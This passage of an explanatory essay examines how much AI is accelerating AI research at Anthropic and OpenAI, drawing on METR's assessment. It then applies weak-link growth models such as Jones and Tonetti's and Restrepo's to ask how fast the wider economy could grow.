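The results differ partly because they describe different periods. Tadepalli's conditions describe where research is heading if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. AI would eventually do nearly all the work, so doubling its efficiency would nearly double research effort, provided that capability keeps up. Cunningham and colleagues measure a period when people still did much of the work. If AI supplies a fifth as much labour as people do, doubling its efficiency raises total labour from 1.2 to 1.4,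 counting human labour as 1, a gain of at most 17%. The feedback loop can therefore be too weak now and become strong enough later, even if the return to research stays the same.

The papers also use different evidence. Tadepalli infers the automated share from AI's performance on well-defined tasks with clear answers, and assumes that laboratories can make full use of those abilities. Cunningham and colleagues start from productivity in a real laboratory, so their figure already reflects the time engineers spend checking AI's work or waiting for experiments. Their figure is therefore the better guide to the present, even though it relies on engineers' self-reports.

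Repeating Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for each new model would help to show whether the difference is mostly timing. If it is, the gain per point should rise to about 15% as AI takes over more of the work. If the gain levels off well below 15% while time horizons continue to grow, then something Tadepalli leaves out, such as experiments or judgement, is probably the weak link.

### Loops that pass through other sectors

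Both calculations hold computing hardware fixed. But better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues analyse such loops with a theory from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), which treats AI as one sector in a network of sectors that help one another advance.

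With several sectors, a single elasticity is no longer enough. The theory uses a matrix, a grid of numbers for how strongly the level of each sector speeds up progress in itself and in every other. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. For two sectors that could not do so alone, the condition is:

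(1 − a)(1 − d) < b × c

Here a and d are the effects of each sector on itself, and b and c are their effects on each other. Suppose software and chip design each have an effect of 0.7 on their own progress and 0.4 on the other's. Progress in either one alone would slow down, but together they accelerate, because (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09 is less than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Someone who studied software alone would wrongly conclude that an explosion was impossible.

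Weak links do more damage within a feedback loop than between loops. The elasticities around a loop multiply, so the feedback stops if any step stops responding to the one before it. The effects of separate loops add, so a strong loop can make up for a weak one. If a shortage of experiments stalled software research, AI companies could still spend their growing revenue on new data centres, although progress would then have to wait for construction.

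## How much faster has AI research become as laboratories automated it?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published data on how much of their own research AI now does, which lets researchers compare the weak-link view with real laboratories. If the tasks in AI research depend strongly on one another, large gains on some of them should produce much smaller gains overall, and the work people still do should become the constraint. Both have happened at Anthropic. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, but its models improve only about twice as fast. That doubling is still more than a simple weak-link calculation would predict from that much extra code.

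### Gains on single tasks

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes. But the share is a poor measure of productivity. If engineers spent as long instructing Claude as they used to spend typing, the share would be just as high, but they would get no more done.

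The amount of code merged is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had hardly changed for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself. It climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality.

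In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. That condition excludes work that people took on only because AI made it easy. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March to have been somewhat below fourfold.

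The largest number comes from a fixed test in which Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The test also measures how fast the code runs rather than how fast research gets done.

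Another project came closer to complete research. Claude agents looked for ways in which a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

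In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company reports that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments than before. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

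OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person works in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries or better models. A failed run adds as much to the figure as a successful run of the same length.

### METR's estimate for the whole company

METR tried to measure the overall pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded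 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

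METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers this estimate substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

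Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. The public evidence is compatible with a small acceleration, so confidence in a doubling depends on trusting METR's reading of evidence it cannot publish.

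Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, although both relied on the company's data. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the document's private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speedup as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. To meet the threshold, the company must also find it plausible that AI caused the difference. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic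 has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

### From eight times the code to twice the pace

How much faster should a laboratory progress when its engineers write eight times as much code? METR's notes include an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, each researcher's output more than doubles. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that every line is worth as much as before. If coding becomes s times as fast and researchers divide their time in the best way, their total output rises by a factor of U:

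U = [½s^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

The amount of code rises by a factor of s^σ × U^(1−σ). Setting this to eight gives the following results.

| σ between coding and other work | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Total output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

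The last column barely changes. If coding and other work are strong complements, coding must have become extremely fast, and researchers have moved most of their time to other work. If they are substitutes, coding has sped up much less, but researchers now do little else. The share of time researchers spend coding would therefore help to estimate σ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers how its researchers divide their time.

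A strict weakest-link model, with σ at zero, doesn't fit the eightfold figure. A researcher who stopped coding could at most double the other work, so any code beyond twice the original amount would be useless. Either the two kinds of work are not strict complements, or people at Anthropic merge a great deal of code that adds nothing to research.

A more productive researcher still needs chips for experiments. With equal weights on researchers and experiment compute, 2.8 times as much labour multiplies research effort by 1.5 if σ between them is 0.5, and by 1.7 if it is 1. Part of AI progress comes from hardware growth, which faster coding doesn't speed up. If half of progress comes from software, as Forethought assumes, and software improves in proportion to research effort, the gains shrink as follows.

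| What increases | By how much |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8-fold |
| All work per researcher | 2.8-fold |
| Research effort, including experiments | 1.5- to 1.7-fold |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.2- to 1.3-fold |

This is close to what some researchers expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's central estimate is well above that range. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it made overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. Since the growth of training compute did not speed up, software must have improved 2.6 times as fast as before. That would take almost seven times as much research labour if σ between researchers and experiments is 1. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because adding labour can at most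 double research effort.

METR's central estimate may be too high, as its range includes a speed-up of 1.3. AI may also be doing more than writing code. An AI system that makes experiments run faster, or chooses more informative ones, gives a laboratory more results from the same chips, which helps even if researchers and experiments are strong complements. Timing also matters, because the code figures are from the spring and METR's assessment is from the autumn, when Anthropic had better models.

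If METR's estimate is roughly right, it is evidence against Whitfill and Wu's near-zero σ for researchers and frontier experiments, which implies that extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra experiments. The evidence is indirect because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the gain came from more labour and how much from better use of chips.

### Other explanations for the numbers

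**Low-value code.** When code takes less effort to write, people write code that wasn't worth writing before. A post from Redwood Research gives this reason for guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer to spend four years on the fixes, so they were probably worth less than that much of an engineer's time. If only half of the new code is useful, useful code has risen fourfold, and output per researcher doubles instead of rising 2.8-fold when σ is 1. A doubling of the overall pace would then be even harder to explain by coding alone.

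The survey's self-reported fourfold gain may be wrong. Anthropic cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. But even if each researcher did become four times as productive, the company's overall pace could still have only doubled, because the number of experiments did not quadruple. METR's estimate of the overall pace also relies on benchmark scores and other internal data, so excluding the survey would not eliminate the acceleration.

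A better research assistant speeds up today's experiments, but the results appear only in models that the laboratory trains later. Scores from October may therefore miss much of the benefit of the latest AI tools. According to Brinsa, METR removed one delay by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to a model, which also lets it include models that were never released to the public. An average over the whole year would also understate the current pace if AI contributed more in September than in January.

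A single unusually good model could look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone might be explained by Mythos being one large jump, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

**New training methods.** The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, when people still wrote almost all the code. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. METR measures the new doubling against a period that began in March 2024, which already includes most of that faster growth. But a second breakthrough in training methods could have caused the new doubling. METR has seen the private evidence, and its 80% figure implies that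 this is not the main cause, but its public evidence can't rule it out.

**More compute** is a less likely explanation because METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster. METR's finding is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic moved compute from one use to another. A company could speed up capability research by moving chips from safety work, even if its total supply grew at the usual rate. According to Bot Mutiny, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work. There is no evidence that Anthropic moved chips from safety work to capability research, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now proposes regular figures on how laboratories use their compute.

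Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it is an imperfect check on whether AI progress is accelerating, because companies' combined revenue can grow faster even when no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total increased the combined growth rate without either company having to grow faster. Similarly, a laboratory's overall rate of progress could rise if the fastest-improving kinds of research became a larger part of its work.

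### The work left for people

Human code review was among the first constraints to appear. Anthropic reports that it became a bottleneck as its engineers merged more code, and cites Amdahl's law. If reviewing code used to take a tenth of engineers' time, and each line still takes as long to review, eight times as much code would take up four-fifths of their time and ten times as much would take up all of it.

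Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review, with Claude now reading each proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is a large improvement to a weak link, but someone else would still have to catch the other two-thirds. If bugs increase in proportion to code, eight times as much code with automated review would still contain more than five times as many uncaught bugs of this kind.

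Choosing what to do next is harder to automate than solving a problem that someone has already chosen. On the most open-ended engineering tasks that people give it, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another Claude model graded the results. In one case, someone decided that a fault crashing tens of thousands of training jobs was worth fixing, and Claude traced it in about two hours. A person would have needed two or three days.

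To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed each Claude model only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the person or the model had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

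These were moments when the person had chosen badly, so a 64% win rate doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement. In another 127 moments, when the person's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both results hold more generally, Mythos Preview would match people overall only if about two-thirds of people's decisions were detours. Nobody knows in advance which decisions are detours, so a researcher who always followed the model's suggestion would avoid some of them but also abandon many good ideas.

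Later evidence also shows weak judgement by models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI systems. METR employees considered none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

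Agents still struggle with some engineering work as well as with judgement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Some of this engineering should be easy to test automatically, so a laboratory may have several different kinds of weak link at once.

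Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. When AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck often moves to others, such as testing and checking. A longer backlog can still be useful if researchers pick the best ideas from it, but picking them also requires judgement.

Anthropic argues that research could keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste. It thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that choosing a direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and people did nothing else, the same staff could direct up to 20 times as much research, even with strict weakest links. But people also have to review code and decide which results to trust. If those tasks brought the human share to 20%, the limit would fall to 5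 times. A shortage of chips could lower both limits.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence that no weak link will soon stop progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, a rising share of automated research can't show whether the last tasks will be automated too, and the pace of research can double even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

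Data from the next year should help distinguish a temporary constraint from a lasting one. If Anthropic's engineers merged 20 or 30 times as much code as in 2024 and its models still improved only twice as fast as before October 2025, then review, judgement or experiments would be keeping almost all of the extra work from speeding up progress. If the overall pace rose as well, the company would be removing its weak links about as fast as they appeared.

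## How fast could the economy grow if some work still needs people?

A laboratory can double the pace of its research and still be a tiny part of an economy in which most people teach, build, nurse and drive. Economists have long studied what happens to growth when some kinds of work improve much faster than others. In the 1960s, William Baumol used this difference to explain why concerts kept getting more expensive. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more per hour. Orchestras have to pay enough to keep musicians from taking other jobs, so the price of concerts keeps rising relative to that of manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

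Work that still needs people can slow growth by shifting spending towards work that improves slowly. Suppose workers can move freely between two kinds of work, each of which at first receives half of all spending. Productivity rises 10% a year in one and 0.5% in the other, so overall productivity initially grows about 5% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5, the slower-improving work takes up 90% of spending after about 46 years, and growth has fallen to about 1.5%. Growth keeps falling towards 0.5%, however fast the other kind of work improves. If σ were above 1, spending would shift towards the faster-improving work and growth would rise towards 10%.

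Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines gradually take over tasks from people. If σ is below 1 and people keep a fixed set of essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which those tasks improve. Faster growth can continue for as long as that set keeps shrinking. Growth can become explosive only if machines take over every task, including those that produce new ideas.

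### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use American data to put numbers on this theory, in a paper they still call preliminary. In their model, if an hour of a worker's time costs twice as much as an hour of a machine's, the firm switches to the machine once it does half as much per hour. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. This gives:

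productivity growth = baseline improvement + machines' share of income × machines' lead

Productivity growth, the growth in output that more workers and machines don't explain, has averaged 1.2% a year in private business since 1950. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline improvement, which is people's progress at their own tasks plus any gains that affect all tasks, contributed at most −0.1%. They also estimate that machines, which received 35% of income, improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This difference is the machines' lead.

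They also calculate what would have happened if no more tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950. Machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42%. Productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. If this is right, most growth has come from giving machines new tasks, and very little from making them better at the old ones.

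The result relies on an AI system's estimates of when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants for this work, but used OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they had it list at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimate what fraction of each task machines performed in each decade. On average, the human share of tasks in private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023.

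In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the "weak link" in their results. A check in the March version found that if the true automation rate were half as high, the minimum estimate of the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that machines' faster improvement drove growth. Changing σ from 0.3 to 0.1 has a smaller effect, reducing the lead to 2.2 points and the lost growth to 57%. The list of tasks also leaves out work that has appeared since 1950. If people do most of that work, their true share is above 19%.

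### Why σ might be 0.3

Jones and Tonetti use studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital to guide their choice of σ. A 2022 review of this literature by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues supports an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young estimated 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021. All of these are upper limits on σ between tasks.

These upper limits are good evidence that σ is below 1 but weak evidence for any particular value. They can't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.1, and if the highest of these estimates is correct, they can't rule out 0.6 either.

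The falling share of income that goes to computers also suggests a low σ, but the share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to its peak of 4.3%. Firms were probably finding new tasks for computers fast enough to outweigh the fall in computer prices. The share likely began to fall around 2000 because new tasks came more slowly, not because σ changed. Income shares therefore depend on both σ and the speed of automation, so it is hard to estimate one without knowing the other.

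### If all office work became free

The table shows how much the country's GDP would rise if machines did some kinds of work in unlimited amounts. Jones and Tonetti estimate this using the ceiling for the case where workers don't change tasks.

| Work that becomes free | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

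Cognitive work here means anything a person could do remotely with a computer, and is assumed to account for half of all labour income. The reported gain at σ = 0.3 is 18%, though the formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist describes a later calculation by Jones in which cognitive work makes up half the economy's inputs and GDP still rises by only 19%. That result matches a σ of 0.2, whereas a σ of 0.3 would give a gain of 35%.

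Spread over ten years, a 19% rise would add almost 2 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling American growth per person for that decade. The calculation assumes that the replaced office workers produce nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, that work would have twice as many workers, and GDP would rise by about 48% when σ is 0.3. Many of them would be less good at it, so the real gain would probably be somewhere in between.

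### Two simulations

The ceilings are calculated for a fixed list of automated tasks, but Jones and Tonetti let the list grow in their simulations. Output funds research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. One simulation continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Both use a σ of 0.3.

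| | Past automation continues | Everything resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

Slides Jones presented in May 2026 give somewhat higher figures. In the faster simulation, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% in 2040 and income is 3.2 times what steady growth would give.

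Each simulation has three possible endings. Machines may eventually do every task, people may keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share may shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti find that if past automation continues, nobody could tell the three apart for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task and drops to 0.5% a year if people keep 3%. The 0.5% is Jones and Tonetti's guess at how fast people get better at their work.

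In the faster simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. A real economy would reach physical limits first, so the equations stop describing one before income becomes infinite. If the whole world followed this path, it would still be a slow takeoff by Paul Christiano's definition, because world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year.

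Whether growth eventually explodes depends on small differences. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ (phi), for the case in which the human share shrinks towards zero. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the faster simulation and 0.95 in the slower one, where growth would settle at 19% a year in the very distant future. In the January version, growth did explode in the simulation of past trends, but income in 2060 was only 19% higher than under steady growth, compared with 13% higher in the March version. The model's results are therefore fairly stable for the next few decades but very unstable for the distant future.

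AI could be dangerous even while growth is slow. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before it raised GDP by much.

### Aiming research at the scarce tasks

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* responds to the January version of the paper, which did not yet include the simulation based on the computer industry. Coey accepts the paper as an account of the past but doubts that its structure will suit the future.

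One objection is that the model has new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, while in practice research should go where it is most needed, because a company that automates a bottleneck can charge a great deal for it. Firms had the same incentive in 1950, so the historical data already include their efforts to automate their most expensive tasks, and the human share still fell by only about 1.7% a year. Coey would need to show that AI makes research easier to direct at bottlenecks than it used to be.

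Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment in AI. The model arguably includes them already, because it treats machines as perfect replacements for people in any task the machines can do. Adding digital workers that can't rewire a house wouldn't ease a shortage of electricians. The proposal would change how fast machines improve, so the disagreement is about the speed of automation.

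The model also can't represent AI that improves itself, since it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from ideas about anything else. But even if a software intelligence explosion made all cognitive work free next year, the ceilings of 19% or 48% would still apply at σ = 0.3 until machines could also do the physical work. To get past them, AI would have to design better robots and someone would have to build them.

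Coey is most persuasive about the parameters. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas will keep getting harder to find at the past rate, but AI might help scientists search old work and choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti's research equation represents this difficulty with an exponent of −2. Changing only that exponent to −1 would raise Φ from about 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an eventual explosion. Nobody has good evidence on how AI will affect the exponent. Even at −1, income would take a long time to move far from its old path, as it did in the January version.

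Coey's last point is that AI may make people better at the tasks they keep. A teacher with a good AI assistant, for example, may teach better even though the class still needs a teacher. If such help made people 3% better at these tasks each year, long-run growth would not fall below about 3%, compared with 0.5% in the model, but it would still not explode.

### Robots by 2030

The blogger Bayesian Investor heard Jones present the model and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation. Bayesian Investor and Jones agree on much of the theory. Bayesian Investor thinks σ will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak link, and that this will happen soon, because robots will do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably keep for several decades,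 such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will do better than people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

The case for this is that what AI systems learn on one task now carries over to others, which was not true of earlier machines. Bayesian Investor cites METR's time horizons and argues that the same pattern will hold for physical work. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show such a break.

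Seventy years of combine harvesters and spreadsheets may be a poor guide to machines that learn. But the time horizons come from software tasks, and the pattern doesn't carry over even to all computer work, since AI's success on freelance projects hardly depends on their length. As a warning, Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Good robots would also have to exist in large numbers. In Korinek and Suh's model, automating more tasks adds nothing when there are too few machines to do them.

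σ would also still matter. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the weak links after 2030. At 30% annual growth, output doubles in less than three years, so the number of power stations would have to grow at a similar rate unless the economy could use much less energy per unit of output. How easily it could do that depends on the σ between energy and everything else.

### Which work is essential?

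Every task in Jones and Tonetti's model is essential, so even a few that machines can't do eventually hold back the rest. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different conclusion by separating bottlenecks, which growth can't do without, from "supplementary" work, which is valuable but which the economy can grow without expanding. Restrepo lists producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and science among the bottlenecks, and suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

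Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of computing power can replace a person in any task and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Suppose that people alone still grew all the food while machines produced more and more of everything else. Food would become so valuable that firms would automate farming, even if that took an enormous amount of computing power. The same argument applies to every other bottleneck. It doesn't apply to supplementary work, whose value stays limited, so people may keep some of that.

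In the long run, output becomes a sum:

output = A × (computing power + computing power that workers save) + the value of supplementary human work

A is the output added by one more unit of computing power. The workers in the brackets do the same work as machines. Because people's contribution is now added, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, and output grows as fast as computing power. People still earn wages, but no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Their share of total income falls towards zero.

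Much of Restrepo's apparent conflict with Jones and Tonetti comes from different assumptions. In their terms, Restrepo describes an economy in which machines can do every essential task, and they also find that weak links disappear in that case. Restrepo disagrees with them about whether some essential task could stay beyond machines forever, and assumes that none could. For example, Restrepo argues that enough computing power would make up for the lack of a therapist's human touch, since few people would insist on a human therapist if a far better AI therapist were always available.

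Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that this can't work for sport, because people pay to see the human struggle. But they also show that Restrepo assumes more than he needs to. Output can grow without limit if machines can do a sufficient group of tasks, even if that group leaves out some work, so athletes can stay human without limiting growth.

Their other doubts are harder to answer. More computing power doesn't create more rare minerals. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their income on things such as healthcare, education and entertainment. Work that looks supplementary now could later become a large part of what people want, and if they want humans to do it, Baumol's cost disease returns.

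Restrepo is also describing the long run and gives no date. He estimates that the world's computers can do about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On these estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match that of the brains in 16 to 23 years. This comparison is very rough, and AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

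Growth in computing power may also slow down. Thompson and colleagues show that the annual improvement in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% around 2000 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They also cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

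### Products that avoid the scarce work

An economy can also get around a scarce task by no longer needing it. The telegraph, and later email, sped up messages by carrying them without horses. If human carers or electricians become very expensive, companies have a strong reason to invent homes that need less care and wiring that snaps together. Across the whole economy, buyers can also switch to products that use little of the scarce work, as Houthakker's argument about firms suggests.

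Jones and Tonetti treat such inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers still till the soil, but they have moved from hand tools to an ox and plough and then to satellite-guided tractors. Email would likewise be a new way to deliver a message. They chose this approach partly because adding truly new tasks to a weak-link model can reduce output, since each added task can hold back the rest. They also tried a version in which inventors create new varieties of goods, and report that it gave many of the same predictions, but they leave a full treatment to future research.

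In the formulas, a task the economy no longer needs has the same effect as one that machines have taken over, because people can spend their time on something else. New products that make tasks unnecessary therefore speed up the removal of weak links without changing σ between the remaining tasks. The best reply to the optimists is that people have invented such products for the past 150 years, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. To raise growth above that rate, AI would have to bring about such products faster than electricity, engines and computers did.

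### Speed matters more than σ

Most of the critics could accept a σ well below 1, but they reject the assumption that people will hand over tasks as slowly as before. Jones and Tonetti's own simulations support this objection. Both set σ at 0.3, but one reaches 2.5% growth in 2075 and the other can reach infinite income before 2060.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula for the strength of the feedback:

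Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ))/growth rate of output

With their figures for private business, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. The historical economy is almost exactly on the line between ordinary and explosive growth, so σ matters a good deal near the historical pace of automation and much less at faster rates. With people's improvement and output growth unchanged, an automation rate above 2.5% a year eventually makes growth explode even if σ is zero. The rate in the computer industry has been 4.2%.

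A fall in the human share of tasks from 67% to 19% over 73 years is a decline of 1.7% a year. Tadepalli estimates that software improvements alone are shrinking the human share of AI research tasks by 69% a year, which is 116% as a continuous rate comparable with the 1.7%. The human share halves about every 40 years at Jones and Tonetti's rate and about every seven months at Tadepalli's. The table shows, as continuous annual rates, how fast the limit on output would grow in each case if workers could move to the remaining tasks.

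| Automation rate | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business, 1950–2023) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 4.2% | 6.0% | 10.8% |
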